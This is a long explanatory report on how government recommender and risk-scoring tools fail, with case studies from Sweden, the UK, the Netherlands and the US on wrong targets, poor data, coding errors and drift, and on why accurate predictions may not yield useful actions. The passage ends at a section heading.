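# Recommender systems in government decision-making: how they fail, how their errors spread, and how to detect faults early

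## What is a recommender system when a government uses one?

A recommender system in government is software that scores, ranks or matches cases and recommends an action to the official who decides. Employment services use such tools to choose who gets help finding work, benefit agencies use them to pick claims to check, and migration authorities use them to place refugees. The official, who may be a caseworker, a judge or an immigration officer, remains formally responsible for the decision. The affected person or family usually doesn't see the recommendation.

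In 2020 the Swedish Public Employment Service launched Prepare and Match, a programme in which jobseekers get training or guidance from a provider they choose. When a caseworker opens a jobseeker's file, the case management system shows a recommendation that classes the person as too near to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far from the job market, along with a ranked list of ten factors. The caseworker discusses enrolment with the jobseeker in a meeting and then decides. The agency sends a letter to jobseekers who are accepted, but a jobseeker who is refused gets written reasons only on request. These details come from *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic study of the agency's letters that draws partly on what the agency disclosed between 2021 and 2023.

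How much the caseworker decides is less clear. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* describes the recommendation as one part of the caseworker's overall assessment. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) reports that the agency tells caseworkers to generally follow the recommendation, though they may override it in individual cases. In November 2026 Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, opened an inspection that will also examine whether the system in fact makes automated decisions (Lund, *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, 2026).

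### A narrow and a broad meaning

Computer scientists mostly use "recommender system" more narrowly, for software that predicts which item a user will accept, such as a film, a book or a pair of shoes. *A Survey of Recommender System Techniques and the Ecommerce Domain* (Hossain, Palash and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual methods. Content-based filtering suggests items similar to those the user chose before, collaborative filtering suggests items that other users with similar tastes chose, and hybrid systems combine the two.

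In the broad sense, which fits most government tools, a recommender system is any system that recommends a decision by learning from data on many people or applying rules to such data. It might recommend a fraud review or a place on a training course. Like commercial recommenders, these systems assume that data about one person can be used to judge similar people. The Swedish agency assesses a jobseeker's prospects from how others with similar characteristics have fared, much as a film service predicts one viewer's taste from the tastes of similar viewers.

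Some recommender systems in this broad sense do not learn from data. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, which caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola is a business rule engine. Its makers turned the written law into conditions that a computer can check, legal experts validated the result, and the caseworker makes the final decision. It is disputed whether such software counts as artificial intelligence. The definition in the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* covers systems that infer outputs such as recommendations from their input, but the same chapter records the view that rule-based systems fall outside the term. The classification makes little difference to an applicant, since badly coded rules and badly trained models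 can both mislead a caseworker.

The main government uses are these:

- Matching people to jobs or places. Switzerland's migration agency tested a tool called GeoMatch, which recommends the canton where refugees are likeliest to find work, in the trial reported in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026).
- Choosing claims to review, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has done with housing benefit.
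- Scoring risk or need, for example to decide which homeless people get housing support first.
- Proposing enforcement actions, as the British immigration tool IPIC does.
- Suggesting public services to residents, an application that Kamolov and Aleksandrov (2022), in *Algorithmic modeling of public recommender systems*, worked out for Moscow and two Russian regions.

### From the record to the outcome

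The chain begins with records, many of which an agency collected for some other purpose. Developers select the model's inputs from these records. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, the Swedish model had 26 inputs, including age, gender, education, earlier unemployment, and facts about the jobseeker's postal area such as its levels of income and citizenship.

A model or a set of rules then turns the inputs into a score or a category. The Swedish tool uses a neural network, a type of model that learns from past examples how to weigh its inputs. The agency trained it on 1.1 million profiles from a ten-year period, each a snapshot of one jobseeker at one moment. The network estimates the probability of each of 14 future employment statuses, and the tool adds two of these probabilities to get the chance that the person will have a permanent or temporary job within six months.

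To turn a probability into a recommendation, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool proposes action. The Swedish tool needs two boundaries to separate its three outcomes, and their position depends on how long the person has been out of work as well as on the estimated job chance. A jobseeker with a 40% chance who lost a job two weeks ago is classed as too near to the job market. The agency occasionally adjusts these boundaries, partly to meet volume goals that follow from its budget. A person can therefore move from "suitable" to "too near" even if their circumstances haven't changed.

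When the number of places is fixed, an agency may rank people and serve them from the top down until the places run out. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyze how this affects people near the cut-off. Suppose a city has 100 housing places, with 80 people in the category of highest need and 40 in the next. All 80 get a place. If the other 20 places are assigned at random among the 40, each person has a 50% chance of getting one. If four more people enter the top category, only 16 places remain and the chance falls to 40%. Anyone in a lower category gets nothing in either case. Under a ranking, unlike a fixed threshold, each person's result depends on who else is in the queue.

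The tool then shows officials its result, which may appear as a score, a colour, a category or a list of reasons. This display is often all they know about how the tool reached its result. The official then follows the recommendation or overrides it, and the share of recommendations that officials follow is called the acceptance rate. Berman and colleagues point out that a caseworker assisted by a tool may perform differently both from the tool alone and from a caseworker without it. A good test score for the model therefore doesn't show whether the resulting decisions are good.

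The agency then acts on the decision, for example by enrolling someone, visiting a home or stopping a payment. It may later record an outcome, such as a jobseeker finding work or a reviewer finding an error in a claim. This record matters because the agency will use it to judge the tool and perhaps to train the next version.

### How this differs from shopping

A web shop recommends products to the person who will live with the result, but a government tool usually advises an official whose decision affects someone else. A high acceptance rate, which is a fair sign of success in a shop, then shows only that officials agree with the tool or find it easier to go along with it. Some government tools do advise the affected person directly. For example, *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) tested occupation recommendations for jobseekers with the French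 public employment service.

Government recommendations are also harder to refuse. A customer can scroll past a book suggestion, but a Swedish caseworker who wants to overrule a negative recommendation has to contact a special working group, and the jobseeker cannot ignore the recommendation at all. The OECD argues that governments owe the public a greater duty of care than companies do, especially in fields such as welfare, immigration control and law enforcement. Moon and Guha add that public prioritisation tools often rank the most vulnerable people in a society.

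Government recommender systems can also get slower and less complete feedback. A film service learns within minutes that a viewer switched off, but an employment agency has to wait months to learn whether someone found a job, and it never learns about some errors. *Administration by algorithm* (Bannister and Connolly, 2020) illustrates this with hiring software. The employer will probably notice in time if the software recommends a poor applicant, but nobody finds out if it rejects an outstanding one, so the software cannot learn from that mistake. Similarly, if a tool wrongly passes a benefit claim as correct, the error stays hidden unless someone checks the claim anyway.

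### A worked example

Suppose an agency handles 100,000 benefit claims and 4% of them are wrong. This 4% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the feature the tool is meant to detect. The tool flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,200 | 9,600 | 12,800 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 86,400 | 87,200 |
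| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The 9,600 correct claims with a flag are false positives, and the 800 wrong claims without one are false negatives. Of 12,800 flags, 3,200 are right, or one in four. Many people find this surprising in a tool that catches 80% of errors. The reason is that correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces a large number of flags. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of wrong claims that the tool flags and *f* for the share of correct claims that it flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

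*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The tool may still be useful. An official who picks files at random finds an error in one in 25, while an official who picks from the flagged files finds one in every four. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the tool's usefulness, because the tool classifies 89.6% of the claims correctly, while one that never flagged anything would reach 96%.

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more wrong claims. If a stricter setting catches half of the wrong claims and flags 3% of the correct ones, it produces 2,000 true flags and 2,880 false ones. About 41% of flags are then right, but the agency misses 2,000 wrong claims, up from 800. Choosing between the settings requires a judgment that no calculation can settle, about how much a review harms a family whose claim was correct and how much the public is harmed when a wrong claim is left alone.

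DWP's housing benefit tool shows the same arithmetic in real claims. According to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, the department justified the national rollout with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount. In daily use, however, two-thirds of the claims the tool flagged over three years were legitimate, according to official figures in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Big Brother Watch estimates that the needless checks cost about £4.4 million.

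A drop this large can come from a change in the base rate alone, though the model may also have gotten worse. The tool in the example flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones. Two-thirds of the tool's flags will be right in a group where 20% of claims are wrong, but only about a third will be right where 6% are wrong. A pilot on unusually error-prone claims would therefore give too high an estimate of the share of flags that will be right in wider use, even if the software never changed.

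To tell these explanations apart, an agency needs to know the base rate, which it cannot get from flagged cases. DWP estimates fraud and error across the benefit system from a random sample. For the financial year ending in 2025, it sampled around 12,900 claims, contacted the claimants and asked for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details (*Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*).

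### When a deployment is defective

False flags alone do not make a tool defective. The tool in the worked example produces 9,600 of them while working exactly as specified. An agency that knows this can plan for it, for instance by keeping the first check light. The false flags become a problem if the agency believes that most flags are right and treats claimants accordingly.

A deployment is defective when a tool does not do what people rely on it to do because of a fault in its target, data, software, place in the office's procedure or upkeep. The target is the quantity that the tool predicts. It is faulty if, for example, developers wanted to find fraud but trained the model to predict who had been investigated. Data faults include missing and outdated records. A software fault may be as simple as a line of code that reads the wrong field. Faults in procedure and upkeep arise outside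 the program as it was first built. A sound score can go to an official who has no time or authority to question it, and a tool that was accurate at launch can become inaccurate because benefit rules changed and nobody updated it. In the Avola study, municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups identified deteriorating performance as a hazard, along with wrongful denial of benefits and people's inability to contest a denial.

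A tool can also work as intended while serving an aim that many people would reject. Bannister and Connolly warn that some problems in public software "may not be bugs, but features": policies or prejudices that someone built in, knowingly or not. If a government wants to drive a particular group off benefits and its tool reliably finds members of that group, the tool will pass every accuracy check. Better monitoring would only confirm that the tool works as intended, so the remedy lies in politics and the courts. But if someone built in the prejudice without noticing, and the agency relies on the tool to be even-handed, the deployment is defective in the ordinary sense.

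The Swedish thresholds fall close to this line. When the agency moves them to keep enrolment within budget, the tool works as management intends, and a jobseeker who loses a place does so because of a policy. But in its written reasons, the agency attributes the outcome to how near the jobseeker is to the job market and mentions neither the thresholds nor the volume goals. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* criticises this as potentially misleading. A jobseeker who relies on those reasons to contest a refusal will argue about age or work history when the cause may have been the budget. That fault is in the office's procedure and can occur even if the neural network works perfectly.

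## What faults arise in the data, the target and the software?

A recommender system can be defective before any official sees its output. Developers choose a target for the model to predict, collect past cases for it to learn from, and write the code that turns a record into a score, and they can make mistakes at each step. These faults look much the same to an official because each produces a plausible number, but they need different repairs. A tool that predicts the wrong thing needs a better target rather than more data, while a bug has to be fixed in the code itself.

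### The wrong target

Agencies often want to predict something their records don't contain. Developers then settle for a proxy target, a quantity that is easier to measure and that they hope tracks the one that matters. For instance, they may use survival over a few years in place of survival over a lifetime.

That substitution is behind a long dispute about donated livers in the UK. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, replaced regional matching with a national ranking. It expected the change to increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. For most livers from brain-dead donors, software ranks the waiting patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient at the top gets the first offer. The transplant centre can decline an offer, but no doctor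 can override the score, so the scheme is closer to full automation than the Swedish jobseeker tool is.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models behind the score. One estimates how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, the other how long the patient would survive after a transplant. The score is the difference, but both models stop counting at five years. If *W*(*t*) is the chance of being alive after *t* years without a transplant and *T*(*t*) the chance with one, the score is in essence

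∫₀⁵ [*T*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*,

the expected time gained within the first five years.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant gives the younger patient 37 extra years and the older patient 11. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 2 years and the older patient gains 4, so the older patient ranks first.

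Modelling based on patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh showed this pattern in the real score. Patients aged 60 or over had a median predicted survival of 263 days without a transplant, against 861 days for those aged 25 to 49, although standard measures rated their disease as equally severe. With a transplant, the predictions were 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, not far below the five-year ceiling of 1,826. The older group's median score was nearly twice as high as the younger group's.

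Predicted survival after a transplant is capped at five years, and almost everyone's prediction is close to that cap, so this half of the calculation barely affects the ranking. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures need, meaning how soon a patient would die without a new liver. In 2015, three years before launch, a patient group had warned that the cap would understate what younger people gain. The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. Seven patient charities argued in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that longer records now exist and that the scheme should use them.

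In 2023 the Financial Times quoted a liver specialist who thought that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that the score doesn't exclude younger patients entirely, but not whether they get as many livers as they would under a ranking by life-years.

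Allen and colleagues, who include the scheme's developers, found that after it was introduced, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after joining the list rose. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports more mixed results. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since it began, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, over a period that includes the pandemic. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

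The agency promised both to prevent deaths on the waiting list and to maximise life-years. The score may be a reasonable way to prevent those deaths, but its five-year horizon is a defective target for maximising life-years, even if every prediction within the five years is accurate.

The scheme is due for a redesign. PSC Support reported in September 2025 that the draft of an official review recommended a needs-based score that accounts for quality of life, an appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. A needs-based score would at least bring the stated aim into line with what the software has mostly been measuring. Narayanan and colleagues are wary of simply dropping age from the inputs, which is easy to defend in public but often ineffective,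 because the choice of target can matter more for fairness than the list of inputs.

### Poor data

The liver score had a second fault, which came from its data. It predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) brought the anomaly to wider notice. The developers had fitted separate models to cancer patients and to everyone else, using different data sources. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer group was younger or healthier in other ways. The anomaly appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models. During the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension in the pandemic, cancer patients rarely got a liver through the score. The agency revised the estimates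 in October 2022.

Training cases are unrepresentative when they differ systematically from the people the tool will later score. One example is the model Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. The model scored about 30,000 people a year on 315 inputs and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. The people investigated were not a fair sample of everyone on welfare, and few of them were young. When a model has only a few dozen cases from a group to learn from, a handful of frauds can make the whole group look suspicious.

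Dozens of the inputs to Rotterdam's model recorded a caseworker's opinion, such as a view of a person's appearance or motivation. Some free-text comments reached the model only as a yes or a no, so praise and criticism counted the same. The reporters found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score, and that the ranking was only modestly better than chance. The city had already suspended the model in 2021, after its audit office warned about biased results. It also gave the reporters the code, and most agencies have disclosed less.

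In American child welfare, a caseworker's opinion can become a risk factor in the data. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form on which caseworkers rate a family and which more than 30 US states adopted. The researchers used an older dataset of 2,000 cases to compare the ratings with the same caseworkers' notes. The form recorded no risk in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home. For children's ability to protect themselves, the form showed moderate or higher risk in 45% of cases where the notes indicated none. Neither document can be taken as the truth, and a caseworker may have written them at different times, so these gaps measure inconsistency rather than errors in the form. A developer who trains a model on the form alone would not see these disagreements.

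The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the form, as such a developer might. A parent's "cooperation with agency" was one of the strongest predictors, and each step up the scale raised the odds of a higher risk rating by about half. That item records the caseworker's impression of how the parent responded to the caseworker. It correlated strongly with the ratings for parenting skills, nurturance and protection of the child. A parent who distrusts the agency can therefore get several poor ratings from one bad meeting, and the model will add them up as if they were separate facts.

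This model classified 80% of the higher-risk cases and about 87% of the others correctly, but a classification counted as correct if it matched the overall risk recorded on the same form. Such a test can't expose a caseworker's prejudice, because the recorded risk contains the same prejudice.

### Coding errors

A recommender can fail even with a sensible target and decent records if its software mishandles them. A British example comes from the National Data Analytics Solution, a policing project whose founding partners included the Metropolitan Police and the National Crime Agency. One of its models was meant to find people likely to commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or a knife. It would have given everyone known to the police a risk score, for use as supplementary intelligence. A November 2019 briefing published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019)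 described the model as nearly ready for operational use.

The team developing a police model to predict gun and knife offenders found a mistake in the code that defined its training data, Matt Burgess reported in WIRED in 2020 (*Police built an AI to predict violent crime. It was seriously flawed*). The team had believed that the model's precision, the share of its flags that are right, was as high as 75%. After the correction, it was 14% to 19% for the West Midlands and 9% to 18% for West Yorkshire, so at least four of every five people flagged would have been flagged wrongly.

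Mistakes in the code that prepares the data are hard to see in test results. Developers normally set some cases aside for testing, but they prepare those cases with the same code as the rest. If that code picks the wrong people, or includes information that the police would only have after the offence, the test data contains the same mistake and the score looks excellent. To find the mistake, someone has to go back to the raw records, or rebuild the dataset independently and notice that the numbers differ.

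The Home Office rightly stressed that no force had used the model operationally. The episode was partly a success, because the developers found the error themselves and reported it to the ethics committee that oversees such projects in the West Midlands. It was also a near miss, given the briefing a few months before. The committee rejected a proposal to continue with a reworked version. A later briefing from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2021) listed the violence model as paused. West Midlands Police's *Serious Violence Precursors* (2023) describes a separate project, intended to use police data to identify the events that precede a person's involvement in serious violence.

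Coding errors can also enter a tool months or years after its launch. On 11 September 2019, eighteen months after the liver scheme began, NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes and inadvertently introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared as named candidates when a liver became available, and the agency removed it eight days later. People who use such a list can at least see that the number of names has changed. An error in QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator in British doctors' software, was harder to notice because the wrong percentages it gave some patients for years were believable.

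Such mistakes are probably not rare. The Institute on Governance's *Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023) found that basic technical errors were common among eleven public-sector cases. Its researchers deliberately looked for controversies, so the finding doesn't show how common such errors are in government software generally.

### Live-data mismatch and drift

A tool can pass every test and still fail in daily use because it receives different inputs there, a fault called live-data mismatch. A field that was always complete in the training data may be blank in daily use, or one database may record income by the week and another by the month. The model will still produce a score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, faulty inputs of this kind caused a child-welfare screening tool to show staff wrong scores.

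Outdated information causes the same problem. A liver patient's condition can worsen within weeks, and the ranking uses the last results the hospital sent. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* therefore requires transplant centres to send regular updates on every active patient. If a centre is late, the software may rank a patient using results from when they were healthier, even though the code is not at fault.

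Drift is a change over time that makes a tool less accurate. Sometimes the mix of cases changes, as when a factory closes and an employment office starts seeing many experienced welders. Or the cases may look the same while the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a two-year gap in someone's work history meant something different after the pandemic than before it. A tool's recommendations can also create a feedback loop by changing the data it later learns from.

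The liver scheme shows how slowly an agency may respond even when it is looking for the problem. Staff who tried to update the score's estimates got unexpected results and traced them partly to the choice of baseline year. The model in use took the earliest year of patient registrations in its data as its baseline. A results paper from NHS Blood and Transplant records that the Liver Advisory Group agreed in spring 2021 to use the latest group instead, patients registered from 2013 to 2016. The new estimates went live in October 2022, about a year and a half later. In 2025 PSC Support, citing the draft review, complained that some other agreed changes had waited more than five years.

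A change in the law is the most abrupt form of drift, because it changes which answers are right. For example, people might lose a benefit if they have more than €6,000 in savings. A tool flags 1,000 claims a month, and 400 of them are wrong, 300 because the claimant has between €6,000 and €10,000. Parliament then raises the limit to €10,000. The next month, the tool flags the same kinds of claim, but only 100 are wrong. The share of correct flags has fallen from 40% to 10%, although the claimants, their savings and the software have not changed.

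Retraining on past cases would make this worse, because those cases were decided under the old law. The developers first have to work out the right answer to each old case under the new rule. They can do that if the agency kept the savings figure, but not if it stored only the verdict "wrong". A rule engine such as Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, is simpler to repair because someone can edit the limit directly. Until someone does, it will give the wrong result for every claimant whose savings fall between the old and new limits.

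### A taxonomy of failure

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known classification of such problems. It argues that debates about AI ethics tend to assume that the technology works and then ask whether its use is fair, when many deployed systems don't do their job. It sorts the failures into four groups.

| Group | Kinds of failure within it | Example |
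|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Possibly the police violence model, even after correction |
| Engineering failures | Faulty design; faulty implementation; missing safety features | The five-year liver target; Rotterdam's inputs; the police coding error |
| Post-deployment failures | Poor robustness to new conditions; adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | Drift; live-data mismatch |
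| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | A precision of 75% that was really below 20% |

Most of the cases fit a category of failure, and several fit more than one. The police model began as an implementation failure because of an error in its code. Correcting the code exposed a deeper problem. First offences with a gun or a knife are rare, and police records may not contain enough information to predict them. If so, no engineering would have saved the project, and the coding error had hidden that for a while. The wrong figure of 75% also misstated what the model could do, though this was an honest mistake.

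The liver scheme is harder to classify. Whether its target is a design failure depends on what the scheme was for, and its two official aims conflict when one patient will die this month and another has forty years to gain. The taxonomy classifies tools that don't work, but it can't be used to settle which patient should come first, because part of this dispute is about what counts as working.

It also barely covers upkeep. "Poor robustness" describes a model that goes wrong when conditions change, which would include a savings limit moving from €6,000 to €10,000, but this places the fault in the model. When an advisory group has agreed on a correction and the agency takes years to install it, the people in charge already know what is wrong with the software, and the failure lies in budgets, staff and IT. The Institute on Governance's list comes closer to covering this because it includes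 missing governance and agencies that changed their eligibility rules to suit the automation, faults that can exist even when the code has no errors.

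## Does an accurate prediction make a useful recommendation?

Even if a tool has a sensible target, good records and correct code, acting on its recommendations may help nobody. Most government tools predict what will happen to a person, but an official deciding whether to act also needs to know how much acting would change that outcome.

### Risk and effect

The effect of an action, such as giving a jobseeker a training course, is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), where *Y*(1) is the outcome with the action and *Y*(0) is the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same jobseeker, who either takes the course or doesn't. Researchers therefore compare groups, and they trust the comparison most when chance decides who gets the action, as in a randomised trial.

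A risk score predicts, roughly, only what would happen without the recommended action. Suppose an employment agency has 100 places on a course and 200 applicants in two equal groups.

| | Chance of a job without the course | Chance of a job with it | Extra jobs if the group gets all 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 12% | 2 |
| Group B | 50% | 70% | 20 |

A tool that ranks people by their risk of staying unemployed gives every place on the course to group A. The course then produces 2 extra jobs when it could have produced 20, even if the tool's predictions are exactly right.

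Predicted risk limits how much a programme can help someone, because no course can add more than two percentage points to a 98% chance of finding work. Within that limit, risk is a poor guide to who would gain. The Swedish employment service reserves its programme for jobseekers in the middle of the risk range, in effect assuming that they gain most. That assumption comes from whoever set the thresholds. The British liver score comes closer to ranking patients by how much they would benefit, because it compares survival with and without a transplant.

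The distinction between a prediction and a recommendation matters more for some actions than others. If an official reviews a benefit claim and corrects any mistake in it, the gain depends mostly on how likely the claim is to be wrong, so a good prediction is most of what the agency needs. The gain from a letter, a course or a home visit depends on how people respond to it.

### Good predictions and weak actions

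In 2017, UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits, tested a prediction together with an action. It had about 300,000 recipients, and each month around 4% of them were overpaid, usually by a few hundred euros. The main cause was the form for reporting other income. Recipients have to enter their "social security wages", which differ from both gross and take-home pay, and people paid every four weeks often forget to report the second payment in the one month of the year when they are paid twice.

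Dees, de Leoni and colleagues (*What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations*, 2019) trained a model on 73,153 past cases to predict who would have an overpayment. UWV staff then brainstormed three possible actions: explaining the form to recipients in advance, having an employee check and correct it, or asking employers for wage figures sooner. Staff chose to explain the form, and to do it by email because that was cheap. The model picked the recipients and a bulk-mail tool sent the message, so this was closer to full automation than most tools in this report.

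The experiment covered 86,850 people at the Amsterdam branch. UWV used the system for 35,812 of them and handled the other 51,038 as before. From August to October 2017, UWV emailed the 6,747 people whose score was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The predictions were reasonably good. The tenth of recipients predicted to be riskiest accounted for 19% of overpayments, about twice what a random tenth would. Yet 3.8% of the group with the system had an overpayment, compared with 4.0% of the group without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

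Of the 6,747 people UWV emailed, 4,065 opened the message and only 294 clicked through to the agency's website. Among those 294, 10.9% had an overpayment the following month, more than two and a half times the average. These people chose to click, so their higher rate doesn't show that the email confused them. About three-quarters had other income besides their benefit, and half had been through an earlier overpayment. Someone with a complicated form is more likely to look for help and more likely to make a mistake, with or without an email.

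To measure harm, UWV would have to know how often the same 294 people would have made mistakes if it had never written to them. It can't find their counterparts in the other group, because nobody there had a link to click. It could instead compare everyone who scored above 0.8 in both groups, whether or not they opened anything, but that comparison would depend on how UWV formed the groups. Dees and colleagues call the experiment an A/B test but don't say whether they split the cases at random.

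They blame the failure mostly on the email, which seems right, though 81% of overpayments were also outside the tenth that the model rated riskiest. They suggest that old records could have shown beforehand whether people who got help made fewer mistakes. That check has the same weakness as the figure for the 294. If people with hard forms ask for help most often, help will look useless in the records even when it works. The same model might have been more useful if an employee had corrected the flagged forms, because a correct flag would have led directly to a corrected form, but each case would have cost much more.

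Wisconsin's tool was more accurate, but it was less clear what schools should do with its predictions. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to estimate the chance of graduating on time and label the student low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these labels with the outcomes of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, as did 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

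To find out whether the high-risk label helped students, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a threshold. The system labelled students high risk if their estimated chance of graduating, plus a small margin of error, fell below 78.5%. Students just under and just over that line have almost the same prospects, but the department advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first. If the extra attention works, students just under the line should graduate at a higher rate than those just over it. The estimated difference was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped considerably or not at all. The estimate also applies only to students near the line, so it doesn't show whether the system helped those at greatest risk.

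*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The lack of guidance is one likely reason for the weak result, since one school could respond to a high-risk label with tutoring while another did nothing.

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on data about schools and districts. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among the 11% of students whom the full model ranked as riskiest, and 68% among the 11% whom the school-level model ranked as riskiest. A programme that raised each student's chance of graduating by five percentage points would produce about as many extra graduates in either group, because neither group's graduation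 rate is close to 100%. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of all dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working with whole schools or districts is "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

This argument assumes that the programme would help both groups equally, which nobody has measured. A school-level list also leaves out struggling students in good schools. Still, the argument shows that a more accurate ranking may be of little use to an agency if everyone near the top of either list would benefit about equally.

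### Job recommendations

When a tool advises jobseekers directly, the advice is useful only if they also act on it. The French and Swedish employment services have both run very large trials of such tools.

In late 2019, France's public employment service emailed 533,557 randomly chosen jobseekers the names of firms likely to hire them, while 266,740 others got no email. The names came from La Bonne Boîte, the service's website, which uses administrative records to predict hiring. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, who report the experiment in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (2024), designed the matching to balance a firm's likely hiring against how far its jobs were from the person's occupation, and to avoid sending too many applicants to any one firm.

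Over the next four months, the emails made no significant difference to the share of people who found a job. The share who found a short-term contract was 1% (0.14 percentage points) higher, which could be chance (p = 0.09). If the difference is real, about 750 more people found one. But jobseekers were 18% more likely to join a particular firm if their email had recommended it.

These results are compatible because very few people changed where they applied, and the 18% rise was in an outcome that remained very rare. Applications to recommended firms succeeded 2.7 times as often as those to the average firm on the site, so the predictions were useful. However, Behaghel and colleagues infer from a survey that the emails raised the application rate to recommended firms by only about one percentage point, and that one in 143 of the extra applications led to a job.

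The Swedish trial has a similar pattern. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching*, built a recommender from jobseekers' clicks and tested it on the country's largest online job board, randomising both vacancies and jobseekers. They report in an abstract of the results that employment was 0.6% higher within six months of the first recommendations, and that recommending a vacancy raised the chance of working at that workplace by 5%. They found little sign that jobseekers crowded each other out. Gains this small can still justify a tool that costs almost nothing per person.

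Part of the problem may lie in what such tools predict. Developers usually train them to predict clicks, applications or hires, and none of these is the same as what the jobseeker gains. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, work out the difference. In their model, people apply when a job seems worth the effort and the risk of rejection. If *a* is the chance that a person applies and *p* the chance that an application succeeds, the value of showing the vacancy is proportional to

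*p* × [−ln(1 − *a*)].

Here are three invented vacancies:

| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance that an application succeeds | Hires per 1,000 times shown | Value to the jobseeker (relative units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 8 | 16.1 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 20 | 22.3 |
| C | 60% | 3% | 18 | 27.5 |

A tool that predicts applications ranks A first, and one that predicts hires ranks B first, but the jobseeker gains most from seeing C. Showing C leads to slightly fewer hires than showing B, but the jobseeker's high chance of applying suggests that they would be much better off in that job.

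Bied and colleagues tested several rankings in two randomised experiments with the French service. Lists ranked by predicted applications, or by applications and hires combined, drew far more clicks and applications than the two initial lists, one based on stated preferences and the other on predicted hires. The combined list came close to the best possible one, and the list based on applications alone was only slightly worse. So an imperfect target may work nearly as well if it stays close to what people want. These results call for caution, though, because the benchmark for the best possible list comes from the same model as the ranking formula, and the experiments weren't designed to measure the effect on employment at scale.

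### Child protection and officials working alone

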